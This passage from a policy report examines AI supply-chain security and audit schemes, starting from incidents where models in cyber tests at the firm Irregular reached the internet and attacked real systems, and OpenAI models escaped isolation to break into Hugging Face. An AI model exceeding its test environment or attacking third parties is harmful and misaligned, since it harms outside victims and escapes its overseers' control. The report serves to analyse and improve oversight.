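Even a low rate can make an incident fairly likely, because Irregular typically runs thousands of simulations or more before a model's release. With 5,000 runs at Anthropic's rate, the chance of at least one attack on a real system would be about 19 per cent if the runs were independent, but four of Anthropic's six incidents came from the same scenario. Counting those four as one event lowers the chance to about 10 per cent, which is still high for something developers do before every major release.

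Irregular usually has 48 to 72 hours to complete an evaluation. Each of the seven runs Anthropic identified involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work. If the longest was part of a 48-hour evaluation, only about 14 hours remained for preparing the test, reading the records and reporting the results. The attacks usually came late in a run, after hundreds of steps. Ordinary security software was little help in finding them because it flags most of what a model does in a hacking exercise, including all the actions the exercise calls for.

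Lahav blamed human error and time pressure. None of the companies has said who sets the deadlines, but it is most likely a developer with a release date. If so, the developer increases the risk at its vendor by asking for quick results. An auditor who visited only the vendor would see the rushed work and might never learn why it was rushed.

The connection was open during a test in January, but nobody noticed until July. Time pressure does not fully explain the delay, since Lahav called the repair "very straightforward" and said that Irregular made it within a day. Anthropic admits that either company could have caught the problem earlier by checking the connections before a test, monitoring runs as they happened or reading the records more thoroughly.

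Another tester caught a similar problem quickly. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, started a cyber evaluation on 25 July with internet access deliberately enabled. Three days later its monitoring detected unusual data transfers, and it contained the activity within about an hour. It identified 19 events in which models had gone beyond the test, two of them involving an OpenAI model. AISI knew the models could reach the internet, so it had more reason to watch the traffic than a tester who believed the environment was sealed.

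After the incidents, Irregular cut off internet access for all the models it tests, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026). This makes the tests safer but less realistic, since real attackers use the internet. Lahav and AISI have both argued that some models need controlled access to realistic online environments for a test to measure their abilities properly.

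### Two accounts still to come

Anthropic has hired METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, to investigate all four incidents. METR also tests unreleased models, so it has a stake in how the public judges outside testers. METR (2026) said in August that an initial scan of its own evaluations had found no evidence of models attacking third parties.

On 9 September, Anthropic announced an agreement with METR that runs for eight weeks and can be extended. On 20 October, METR published a review of part of Anthropic's risk report, but its posts from late September to that date include no findings on the Irregular incidents. A delay would not be surprising, since METR has acknowledged that a full investigation of this kind of incident could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder.

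Anthropic has promised METR transcripts and interviews with Anthropic employees, but has not mentioned access to Irregular's staff or to the other developers' tests. Even a thorough report from METR could therefore explain how Claude behaved without explaining how one firm's mistake reached four developers.

Irregular promised a white paper on how to run cyber evaluations safely. When Lahav spoke in November, Bloomberg reported that he had so far disclosed few technical details. Its report did not indicate that the white paper had been published. In August, he had published 11,000 words on the future of AI security without explaining what had gone wrong.

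### A risk at the vendor, with no score to improve

The incidents are good evidence that a serious hazard can arise at a vendor and affect several competitors at once. A single supplier's mistake exposed all four developers, though their incidents were not identical.

The 2026 incidents are poor evidence that developers outsource to look safer. The public accounts include no audit score that improved because Irregular did the testing. The developers had good reasons to hire a specialist, and Irregular had openly described its earlier work for OpenAI. The incidents therefore fit the description of a disclosed vendor much better than that of a hidden subcontractor. Knowing whether the developers' certificates covered this work would not show why they outsourced it.

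Anthropic's review also complicates the argument for auditing vendors, because Anthropic found the incidents in records it already held, without inspecting Irregular. An auditor who looked only at Anthropic could in principle have asked whether anyone checked those records for internet access, and found that nobody did so routinely. OpenAI, Meta and Google learned of their incidents from Irregular, so a similar audit might have been less useful at those companies, depending on what records they kept.

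Irregular fits the judgment-proof model less neatly than its size suggests. With 35 employees, it could not pay for a catastrophe, but it had raised $80 million and could probably compensate a handful of companies for the break-ins known so far. It is less clear that anyone will make it pay. Irregular, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta did not tell Martin whether any victims were considering legal action or whether the police had been in touch. Ilia Kolochenko, a lawyer and founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told SC Media that prosecutors would have to investigate if a victim filed a criminal complaint, though that would depend on the country.

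At least two clients, OpenAI and Anthropic, said in August that they were still working with Irregular, perhaps because they considered a firm that had just repaired its controls safer than an untested replacement. But Anthropic set requirements that partners must meet before running unreleased models without cyber safeguards.

### The Hugging Face breach began in-house

Developers would not remove the risk by doing all their testing themselves instead of using vendors like Irregular. In the incident that prompted Anthropic's review, the models that broke into Hugging Face escaped from OpenAI's own test environment. As at Irregular, the safeguards were deliberately off.

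The in-house failure at OpenAI was in some ways more alarming than the incidents at Irregular. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated environment by exploiting a previously unknown flaw, whereas at Irregular the internet connection was already open and the models mostly used basic techniques such as guessing weak passwords. Checking the connections before the test would have prevented the incidents at Irregular, but probably not the escape at OpenAI.

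One breach at a developer and a cluster of incidents at a contractor cannot show which of them runs safer tests, because neither has published how many comparable tests it ran. OpenAI's in-house test also relied on outside suppliers. Its models exploited a flaw in third-party software that OpenAI hosted on its own systems, and OpenAI then had to ask the software's makers to fix it.

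## Compute suppliers: what security assessments show

A testing firm usually has an AI model for a few days, but a compute supplier may hold a copy for as long as the developer trains it or sells access to it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the American research organisation RAND (2024), explains why that copy is worth stealing. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, whereas running a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). A thief who has the weights avoids almost all of the cost and can also ignore the developer's monitoring and restrictions. Most of the evidence about the risk of theft is expert judgement about what attackers could do.

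### The companies behind one cluster

The data centre that OpenAI uses in Abilene, Texas, is a well-documented example. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, a profile based on satellite images, permits and company statements, estimates that all eight buildings were running by 1 November 2026. Their computers use 824 megawatts, and the site cost about $31 billion. Oracle owns the chips, which Nvidia makes. Crusoe, a data-centre developer, operates the buildings and switched on the first phase in 2025, according to RCR Wireless' *Crusoe brings Abilene AIDC online with Oracle partnership*.

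Baxtel's *Crusoe*, an entry in an industry directory, reports that Oracle is Crusoe's customer and OpenAI is Oracle's. A directory is weak evidence of a contract, but the entry is consistent with Epoch AI's account. If it is right, OpenAI may have no direct contract with the company that controls physical access.

The table shows what each company's job could plausibly allow it to access. Epoch AI's profile doesn't name a maintenance contractor, so the last row describes a typical one.

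| Company | Tier | What its staff could reach | What an audit of OpenAI alone would probably find |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, the developer | Scored firm | Weights, code and its own logs | Its access rules and its list of copies |
| Oracle, the cloud seller | One | Servers, firmware and operating logs, plus any weights left unencrypted | A contract and Oracle's certificates |
| Crusoe, the data-centre operator | Two | The physical machines, power and cooling | Little or nothing |
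| Nvidia, the chip maker | Two or deeper | Chip designs and firmware | The names of the chips |
| Maintenance contractor | Two or deeper | Faulty machines and disks, and perhaps diagnostic logs | Little or nothing |

According to its *2025 Annual Report*, CoreWeave, a cloud company specialising in AI computing, rents out machines without a hypervisor, the software that normally divides one machine among several customers, and uses separate processors to keep customers apart. Its storage system keeps copies of customers' data on the machines that hold the chips so that models load faster. Its monitoring software tracks how the chips, network and storage behave, and can report faults directly to CoreWeave's engineers. Those engineers could therefore learn roughly how large a training run was and when it started, without seeing any weights.

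CoreWeave is also a shared supplier. *CEO Michael Intrator's 2025 Letter to Shareholders* claims that nine of the ten leading model providers rely on CoreWeave's cloud. The letter does not name them, and Intrator has an obvious reason to impress investors. If the claim is roughly right, a flaw in how CoreWeave separates its customers could affect more developers than the mistake at Irregular did.

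CoreWeave's committed contracts last about five years on average, and customers generally pay for the capacity whether or not they use it. A developer that lost confidence in CoreWeave could move its models elsewhere but might have to keep paying, so CoreWeave may feel less pressure from the threat of losing clients than Mercor did.

CoreWeave may also be less able to pay for an accident than its size suggests. It had $5.1 billion in revenue in 2025 but lost $1.2 billion, and it finances its data centres mainly with debt tied to those assets. If a developer's model were stolen, CoreWeave's lenders might have a claim on the assets ahead of the developer.

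### RAND's security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, identified 38 ways to steal model weights, and defined five security levels, each based on the attackers it should stop. Suppliers must do more to meet each higher level.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Main demands on suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | A reputable software maker and an ordinary cloud data centre |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attempts | A security review of each vendor |
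| SL3 | Crime syndicates and insiders | Security to match the developer's own, and machines that no other customer shares |
| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | At least a separate room for the developer's hardware, and an audit of the hardware's code |
| SL5 | The top-priority operations of the most capable states | Software and hardware from the developer itself or an extremely reliable source |

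A developer does not reach RAND's SL3, even if its own security is excellent, when a cloud provider that could see its sensitive material has only SL2 security. If an auditor scored developers this way, outsourcing to a careless vendor would lower a developer's score. But RAND offers the levels as guidance, not as a compliance scheme, so no one certifies that a developer has reached one.

The levels also suggest that renting computers can reduce or increase risk, depending on the attacker. RAND advises organisations with basic security to rely on established products and cloud companies, because home-made systems tend to introduce new flaws. But it suspects that a standard cloud service is not good enough against state-backed groups. Keeping everything in-house also has risks. Lisa Thiergart, who leads work on a standard for SL5, observes in her talk *Security* that developers sometimes still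 keep weights on researchers' own computers and laptops.

One of RAND's SL4 measures limits how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, for instance with low-capacity cables. If no more than 5 per cent of the model's size can leave in a year, copying the whole model takes 20 years, even if nobody notices the theft. But a thief may not need the whole model, because a compressed or partial copy can still work well. RAND recommends assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the full size, which would cut the time to two years. The limit also doesn't stop someone from carrying a disk out of the building, so the protection depends on the building's guards as well.

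The experts mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about whether states could be stopped. Some thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable ones. Some contributors also have a commercial interest in the subject. Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* lists Dan Lahav, the testing firm's chief executive, as a co-author of the RAND report. The firm sells the kind of expertise the levels call for, though that does not make the levels wrong.

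### The 2026 additions

In a 2024 report, RAND judged SL5 impossible to achieve with the technology then available. In a paper for the American think tank IFP, the report's lead author has since proposed a national programme to reach it. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) is a first draft of what developers would have to do to be ready by 2028 or 2029.

The US government guidance that the draft builds on requires an inventory of tier-one suppliers. Thiergart and colleagues want an inventory of all suppliers, ranked by how critical they are. They also want flow-down clauses, which oblige a supplier to impose the same duties on its own subcontractors. At Abilene, OpenAI would write its security requirements into its contract with Oracle, and Oracle would have to write them into its contracts with Crusoe and any repair company.

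A flow-down clause works only if the supplier will sign it. Thiergart and colleagues warn that chip makers need years to add a security feature, so a developer has to ask for it during chip design. A developer that first asks when it rents a finished cluster has little bargaining power.

The draft also addresses shared weaknesses by requiring traffic between two sites to pass through at least two encryption devices from different suppliers in sequence, so that a flaw in one product does not expose the data. This is practical because several companies make encryption devices. The draft acknowledges that there may be no choice of supplier for the most advanced AI chips, and calls for other precautions instead.

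RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) extends the five levels to the techniques developers use to improve their models and identifies 44 ways to steal them. Limiting outgoing data offers these techniques little protection, because someone can pass on some of them in a brief conversation or learn them from a glimpse of a screen.

### What a cloud seller's certificate covers

Cloud providers can offer customers an ISO 27001 certificate or a SOC 2 report, the same kinds of assurance that LiteLLM advertised. These cover the provider's own controls for the services in scope, such as who may enter a server room and how quickly staff install security updates, but not what customers do with the machines they rent.

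Cloud companies divide security work with their customers under an arrangement they call shared responsibility. The company generally looks after the hardware, the network and the barriers between customers, while each customer looks after its own accounts, code, encryption keys and copies of data. Responsibility for the software in between depends on the service. A customer that rents a bare machine usually maintains the operating system itself, but the company does more of this work in a managed service.

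A serious leak can therefore happen even when the supplier's certificate is sound. RAND cites a 2022 case in which a misconfigured Amazon storage account exposed three terabytes of sensitive airport data. An auditor could have checked Amazon's own controls thoroughly and had no reason to look at how one customer had set up its storage.

Certificates also give little evidence of protection against the strongest attackers. The controls of FedRAMP High, a demanding US government standard for cloud services, are only one of dozens of measures that RAND includes in SL4. If the cloud seller rents its building, its report may not cover the locks and guards, which the landlord's own auditor would check instead.

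### How a chip proves what it is running

A developer can check some things about a rented machine without visiting it. Confidential computing keeps data encrypted except inside a protected part of the hardware, which the machine's owner is not supposed to be able to read. Remote attestation lets the customer confirm that this protection is in place before sending anything valuable. It typically works like this:

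1. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and publishes the means to check that key's signatures.
2. When the machine starts, the chip computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
3. The customer sends a random number, so that nobody can answer with an old recording.
4. The chip signs a statement that contains the fingerprint and the random number.
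5. The customer checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with that of the software it has approved.
6. If both are correct, the customer sends the weights in a form that only a key inside the chip can unlock.

A correct attestation response shows that a genuine chip has loaded the approved software. The customer can confirm this without relying on Oracle's assurance or a site inspection. For this narrow question, attestation is better evidence than a yearly audit because the customer can repeat it every time the machine starts.

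Approved software may still be unsafe. RAND gives the example of a program that reads out a single weight. Running it once is harmless, but someone who runs it often enough can copy the whole model. Thiergart and colleagues note that current systems cannot stop attackers from combining permitted operations in this way. LiteLLM's users had a similar problem in October, when a valid signature confirmed the origin of a malicious program.

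The protection on current chips also has gaps. According to Thiergart and colleagues, Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on a separate processor for part of their protection, so the customer has to trust that processor too. Manufacturers exclude physical attacks from the threats their protection is meant to withstand, so it is weakest against people who can open the machines, such as the building operator's staff and repair contractors. These are also the people an audit of the developer is least likely to cover. Epoch AI estimates that Abilene uses Blackwell chips, but its profile doesn't include whether OpenAI uses attestation there.

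Attestation also depends on trustworthy manufacturing, because someone who alters a chip at the factory can bypass every later check. Thiergart and colleagues propose that developers test a sample of chips before accepting them. This should reveal whether a security feature works as advertised, but it is much less likely to catch a few altered chips. Epoch AI's figures imply that Abilene has roughly 400,000 chips. If someone had tampered with 100 of them, a random sample of 1,000 would have only about a 22 per cent chance of including at least one.

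### Why missing reports prove little

Plexal and the Global Cyber Security Capacity Centre list five notable attacks on technology supply chains between 2018 and 2025. Only the attack on TSMC hit a hardware maker, and none hit a company that sells AI computing or runs data centres. The list is a set of examples, so it does not show that such attacks are rare.

Even a complete list of public incidents would be weak evidence of safety. RAND reports that the most advanced intruders usually go undetected for years. Many of the national security experts it interviewed said the vast majority of the attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. If there had been five thefts from compute suppliers, each with a 10 per cent chance of becoming public, there would be a 59 per cent chance that none had become public. A cloud seller that discovers a theft may also owe its customers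 confidentiality, as Irregular may have.

This argument has limits, since a lack of reports is not evidence of theft either. Outsiders cannot check what RAND's experts know from secret work, and people who spend their careers fighting state hackers may overestimate how often those hackers succeed. Their judgement is a good reason to look for weaknesses at compute suppliers, but it is not a reliable measure of how often theft occurs.

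### Who is using the chips

Layers of contracts can also hide the user of AI chips from the supplier. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips, and a chip maker or regulator that wants to enforce the rules needs to know who ends up using the chips. At Abilene, a record of who owns the chips would name Oracle and omit OpenAI, the user, even though nobody concealed OpenAI's role.

A site's intended user can also change before the chips arrive. Epoch AI's *Crusoe Abilene Expansion* describes a neighbouring site originally planned for OpenAI and Oracle. Nvidia and Meta reportedly showed interest, and Microsoft eventually acquired it. A supplier's record of the intended user from the start of the project would have named the wrong company.

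Someone could deliberately use the same layers to hide. Suppose a developer that is barred from buying advanced chips pays a company in a permitted country to rent them from a cloud seller there. The chip maker sold to an approved buyer, and the cloud seller has a contract with a local customer. An inspector who counted the chips would find every one at its recorded location, because the hidden developer uses them over the internet. Resale can also hide the user, but the chips then usually have to move, and an inspector might notice that they are missing.

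Attestation would not expose this arrangement, since the signature identifies the chip and its software but not who is paying. Confidential computing could even make the hidden user harder to find, because the encryption that prevents Oracle's staff from reading OpenAI's weights would also prevent a cloud seller from seeing what an illicit tenant was doing.

The cloud seller would still know how many chips a customer rents and for how long, and monitoring like CoreWeave's shows how heavily they are used. Ten thousand chips running at full capacity for three months would look odd if the customer claimed to operate a small chatbot. A hidden user could split the work among several sellers to look less suspicious, but this suits running a finished model better than training a large one, which normally needs thousands of chips exchanging data over very fast connections.

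## Which suppliers current AI certificates and audit laws count

An auditor examining the companies behind a data centre like Abilene needs a reason to look beyond the developer and permission to enter another company's building. Current AI certificates and laws rarely provide either. Most of those that cover suppliers make the developer responsible for managing them, and very few have anyone else examine the suppliers' work.

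### A developer sets the scope of its own ISO certificate

Under ISO/IEC 42001, the developer decides which parts of its business the certificate will cover. Clause 4.3 requires it to consider its circumstances and the expectations of customers, regulators and other interested parties when setting the boundaries of its AI management system, and to record them. This allowed AWS to limit its certificate to four services.

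The standard still requires a developer to control any outside processes, products and services that matter to its management system (clause 8.1). In Annex A, a list of controls, A.10.2 covers how the developer divides responsibilities between itself, its suppliers, its partners and its customers. A.10.3 calls for a process to ensure that what suppliers provide fits the developer's own approach to responsible AI. The accompanying guidance recommends monitoring each supplier according to the risk it poses and requiring suppliers to correct faults. Other controls have the developer document its data and computing resources, including where the data came from.

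A developer can leave out a control in Annex A if it justifies the omission in a statement of applicability, but it would struggle to justify leaving out A.10.3 while a cloud company holds its model weights.

An auditor applying A.10.3 to a testing contractor could accept the developer's paperwork without anyone having inspected the contractor's network. A thorough auditor might also ask how the developer knows that the contractor keeps its promises. But the auditor's agreement is with the developer, so the auditor cannot enter the contractor's premises unless the contractor agrees or has already promised access.

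Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) report in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* that leading developers already obtain ISO certificates, SOC 2 reports and outside tests of particular models. They found little evidence that this assurance covered a developer's governance and organisational controls as a whole. If auditors had not yet examined the whole developer, probably few had examined its vendors.

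### Written agreements in the EU

Article 25 of the EU's AI Act divides responsibility among the companies that contribute to a high-risk AI system, such as one that screens job applicants. Its fourth paragraph requires the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) to have a written agreement with any third party that supplies a tool, service, component or process used in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. These duties do not apply yet, because the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest.

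The article names none of the three types of vendor. A labelling or testing firm that worked on a high-risk system could well count as a third party, since the Act's preamble mentions companies that contribute to training, testing and evaluation. A cloud company might also count.

Under the article, a developer such as OpenAI will often be the supplier rather than the provider. If a recruitment company builds a screening tool on OpenAI's model, the recruitment company is the provider, and the written agreement is between it and OpenAI. A testing firm that OpenAI hired has no contract with the recruitment company, which would have to rely on OpenAI for any information about the firm.

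The fourth paragraph also exempts third parties that offer tools or components, other than general-purpose AI models, to the public under a free and open-source licence. The free version of LiteLLM would probably qualify. The exemption makes sense because someone who publishes free code cannot negotiate with every company that installs it. The provider must still make its own system secure, but without an agreement that obliges the supplier to help.

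Separate rules apply to general-purpose models, and many leading developers have signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how to comply with them. Three parts of the code are relevant to vendors. Developers of the most capable models have to let qualified outside evaluators test those models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find a suitable evaluator. They also have to keep a register of the devices and locations where they store model weights, which for a developer at Abilene would presumably include machines that Oracle owns. Finally, the code's documentation form covers how the developer annotated its training data and what resources it used.

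The register may be the most useful of these for tracing, because it starts from the asset to be protected. A list of contracts could easily miss a copy of the weights on a tier-two company's disks. But the code binds companies as model developers, so a cloud company's duties to its tenants would have to come from its contracts.

The code's eighth commitment requires a developer to assign responsibility for assessing its own risk management and to report the results to its board or an equivalent body, according to Gomez and colleagues. The developer can choose how to organise the assessment. One option Gomez and colleagues consider is to outsource internal audit completely, in which case the team that checks the vendors could itself be a vendor. Gomez and colleagues expect outsourcing to raise fewer concerns about independence but to expose more sensitive information.

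### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed proposal for auditing AI developers. It proposes that independent experts with access to confidential information check developers' safety and security claims. It also defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers of an audit know how much confidence to place in it. No developer is obliged to follow the proposal.

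| Level | Length of audit | What could reveal a problem at a supplier | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Little, because the auditor relies heavily on the developer's statements | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Samples of training and testing logs, some training data, records of computing use and past incidents | $1 million or more |
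| AAL-3, high | Several years | All training data, detailed accounts of computing use, and authority to examine any process or decision | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Tests of the chips and short-notice inspections of physical facilities | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for leading developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced. They count METR's review of an Anthropic risk report among the first AAL-1 audits. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become feasible in early 2027 and AAL-4 later that year, if investment began soon.

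They worry most about what they call an abstraction error, in which an auditor examines one part of a developer and draws the wrong conclusion about the whole. For example, an auditor might find that a public product is well protected, even though the developer stores the weights behind much weaker defences. To avoid this, they want auditors to consider a developer's models and systems, its governance, and the computing hardware it uses. Including hardware extends the proposed audits furthest beyond the developer, because much of it belongs to other companies.

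An AAL-3 audit would not detect chips tampered with before delivery, and it could miss unknown flaws in open-source code. At AAL-4, auditors would destroy a sample of the hardware to look for tampering, although a small sample could miss a few altered chips.

An AAL-2 audit might have revealed the problem at Irregular, depending on what the auditor looked for. Only six of the 141,006 runs that Anthropic reviewed included a break-in, so a random sample of 1,000 would have had about a 4 per cent chance of including at least one of them. An auditor who checked whether the models could reach the internet would have needed a much smaller sample, because they could do so in every run.

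Brundage and colleagues focus on developers because many other companies build products on one developer's model. They argue that an audit of a company that builds on someone else's model is fully credible only if the model has been audited too. The same reasoning applies to the developer's own suppliers. If a developer relies on a testing firm to measure how dangerous its model is, an audit of the developer is only as reliable as that firm's tests, unless the auditor repeats them. At AAL-2, the auditor would repeat a sample of the developer's internal tests.

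The proposal also mentions "flow-down" agreements, but these bind the auditor's own subcontractors. A large accountancy firm might lead an audit, hire AI specialists for the technical work and pass its obligations on to them by contract, while remaining responsible for the entire audit. Such an agreement would not require a developer's labelling contractor to impose duties on the firms it hires.

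The agreements address a weakness like the one at Ali Enterprises, where RINA issued a certificate based on another company's inspection. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that a lead auditor could still be a front for a subcontractor that does all the work. They suggest that lead auditors sign their findings, a practice that has improved results in financial auditing.

### California regulates the auditors

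California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed two laws on AI auditing on 9 September 2026. They were meant to stop AI companies from being the only judges of their own technology, according to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*. Both laws focus on who may carry out an audit and how independent the auditor must be.

SB 813 creates a voluntary status for auditors with proven expertise, called independent verification organisations (IVOs). It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Senator Jerry McNerney's office. AB 1405 sets up a compulsory register. From 2029, only auditors on the register may offer or conduct a covered AI audit, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Neither law requires a developer to have an audit.

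SB 813 does not mention a developer's suppliers. Under the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), a covered audit assesses "internal controls, processes, or systems implemented for an AI system or model" that are needed to comply with state law. The word "internal" suggests the developer's own controls. But a cloud company's access rules could also be controls "implemented for" a model, and the definition does not specify who must implement them. An auditor could reasonably include a vendor that runs a control the developer needs for compliance.

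A testing firm could fall under the California laws directly if it became an auditor. The state must write procedures for suspending or removing an IVO, and these must take into account "lapses in cybersecurity". An IVO that left a test environment open to the internet might therefore lose its status. But testing whether a model can break into computers is probably not a covered audit, because it measures what the model can do and does not assess controls, so a firm that did only this kind of work would not have to register.

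The required contents of an audit report may matter more for suppliers than the definition. According to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026), a report under AB 1405 must state the audit's scope and describe its limitations. An auditor who had not examined the developer's testing firm could say so there. But the auditor gives the report to the developer, so a buyer might have to ask for it. Auditors must also keep their reports and supporting documents for at least ten years, which would help an investigator find out later whether anyone had asked about a particular vendor.

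SB 813 allows developers to reuse earlier audits that meet its requirements, and Mondaq mentions ISO 42001 and SOC 2 as possible sources. This saves money, but any vendor the earlier auditor left out will also be missing from the new audit unless the new auditor checks for omissions.

Under SB 813, a developer that is sued can cite an audit as "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) shows that earlier versions of the bill gave certification much more weight, first as a defence against claims for injury or property damage, and later as a reason to presume that the developer had taken reasonable care. Under those versions, a certificate that overlooked the developer's vendors might have shielded the developer from claims over harm that started at one of them. Under the final wording, a court can still ask what the auditor examined.

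Legislators also removed a proposed commission that would have developed state safety standards. BSA, a software industry group, welcomed the change but still had concerns about the bill. The commission might have written rules on suppliers, though nothing suggests that this was planned. The state will now publish criteria for choosing auditors, and it could still ask applicants how they handle outsourced work.

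Newsom has since shortened the timetable with an executive order of 18 September, which requires the state to publish its criteria for IVOs by 1 May 2027 and to open the register of auditors that year. The order also gave officials until 16 November 2026 to advise him on placing IVOs permanently inside leading AI companies. An auditor stationed at Anthropic's offices would have had a better chance of noticing that nobody was reading the test records, but would have learned little about Irregular's network without access to that as well.

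### Fairwork's certificate for the supply chain

Fairwork, a research project based at the University of Oxford, offers a certificate that assesses pay and working conditions throughout a company's AI supply chain, including outsourced work. The certificate is "awarded to the lead company", which might be a developer. Because vendors' treatment of their workers affects the developer's result, moving badly paid labelling to a contractor would not by itself improve that result, provided Fairwork found the contractor.

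The process starts with a map of the companies that supply data work, such as annotation firms and online platforms. According to Fairwork's *Certification Pathways*, assessors then review contracts and interview frontline workers. In a chain like Google's, an assessor who spoke to raters hired through different contractors could discover the pay gap between them. The assessors help the developer write a plan to fix the problems they find, train its staff and suppliers, and return one to two years later to check progress.

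Fairwork awards its Onboard badge to companies that commit to improve, and its Endorsed badge to companies that have met expectations after a follow-up audit. It says in one place that a company can receive the Onboard badge after the first phase of discovery, and in another that it can do so after the risk assessment and action plan. Under either account, a developer could display the badge before any worker's pay or hours had changed.

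Audit reports are confidential unless the company publishes them. Buyers who see the badge may not learn which contractors Fairwork examined, how many workers it interviewed or what it found. Confidentiality may make developers more willing to name their contractors and workers more willing to talk, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the map left out a contractor. A developer can only help to map the firms it knows about, so unauthorised subcontracting could remain hidden unless a worker mentioned it.

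Fairwork's role as adviser is another weakness. It helps to design the improvements and later judges whether they have worked, so a poor result would reflect partly on its own advice. Brundage and colleagues recommend a strict separation between auditing and consulting for this reason. Contractors may well need practical help as much as inspection, but the developer could get that help from someone else.

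The certificate also covers only labour conditions. Mercor could have paid every expert generously and still run the malicious version of LiteLLM.

### How the schemes compare

In the table, "assessed" means that an auditor examines the vendor or its work, and "developer must manage" means that the developer has a duty to do something about the vendor. An auditor may still choose to examine a vendor marked "not mentioned", and other laws may require it. The entries for AB 1405 and Fairwork are based on published summaries of their terms.

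| Scheme | Compute vendors | Data vendors | Evaluation vendors |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | Developer must manage | Developer must manage | Developer must manage |
| EU AI Act, Article 25 (high-risk systems only) | Developer must manage | Developer must manage | Developer must manage |
| EU code of practice | Developer must manage | Developer must manage, by keeping records | Developer must manage |
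| *Frontier AI Auditing* (a proposal) | Assessed, with site inspections at AAL-4 | Assessed through training data, from AAL-2 | Assessed through testing logs, from AAL-2 |
| California SB 813 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless the vendor is an IVO |
| California AB 1405 | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned, unless the vendor is a registered auditor |
| Fairwork | Not mentioned | Assessed for labour conditions | Not mentioned |

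Of the schemes covered here, Fairwork's is the only one already operating that has an outsider routinely assess vendors. No comparable scheme exists for the security of compute or evaluation vendors, even though these companies handle the models. Such a vendor may hold its own security certificate, but the developer's certificate does not depend on what the vendor's auditor found.

### Managing a vendor and examining it

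When a developer manages a vendor through paperwork, much of what it learns comes from the vendor. This works if the vendor knows about its problems and is willing to admit them. Before July 2026, Irregular would probably have told any client in good faith that its test environments were properly isolated. A questionnaire would have recorded this mistaken belief, and an auditor who read the questionnaire at Anthropic would have relied on it. Trying to open a website from one of the test machines would have revealed the mistake within a minute.

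Suppose that 10 out of 100 vendors have a serious fault. If questionnaires reveal 1 of the 10, the developer rejects that vendor and approves 99, of which 9 (about 9 per cent) are faulty. If inspections reveal 7 of the 10, it approves 93, of which 3 (about 3 per cent) are faulty. In both cases, the developer can show its own auditor a complete set of approvals.

Inspection does not always work this well, as the cases of Ali Enterprises and LiteLLM show, and in Plambeck and Taylor's model more inspection can backfire. Good vendor management has its own advantages. A developer that works with a vendor every week can notice a change long before the next annual audit, and a contract can require the vendor to report incidents promptly and let the developer inspect.

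An auditor can learn a lot by asking whether the developer has ever used its right to inspect a vendor. A developer that has done so should have a report of what its staff saw, which the auditor can check against other evidence. Otherwise, the auditor knows only that the vendor agreed to allow inspections.

### Illinois and the White House accord

Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, whereas California lets developers decide whether to have one. Annual audits would let auditors compare a developer's vendors from year to year and ask why a hazardous activity had moved. But a labelling project may last only a few weeks, so an auditor who asked for a list of current contractors could miss several that had started and finished work since the previous audit.

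The federal government has preferred self-regulation. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* (2026) says AI executives met President Trump in late September to endorse that approach. The resulting accord, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee.

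None of those three headings refers to suppliers, but one supplier, Nvidia, is itself a signatory. Nvidia designs the chips at Abilene, and if it keeps its word, an external auditor will examine it. Oracle, which owns those chips, and Crusoe, which runs the buildings, did not sign. Neither did Mercor or Irregular.

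## Whether audits should trace suppliers

Other industries already have ways to deal with suppliers that a company's own audit leaves out. European banks list them in a register, American defence contractors bind them by contract, accountants sometimes test them along with the client, and electronics companies share audits of the smelters they all depend on. These are all forms of tracing, which means finding out who performs an activity and auditing, or at least recording, that party.

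### Registers of suppliers in European finance

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts for computing services. A bank marks the services that support a critical or important function, such as payments, and lists the subcontractors that effectively underpin them. The detailed rules, reproduced in Glama's *DORA ITS register templates*, say the bank must make sure, through its direct supplier, that each of these subcontractors has a standard company identifier. The bank then sends the register to its supervisor.

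The identifiers let supervisors combine the registers. If 300 banks listed the same data-centre company under slightly different names, supervisors might not notice that a fault there could affect all 300.

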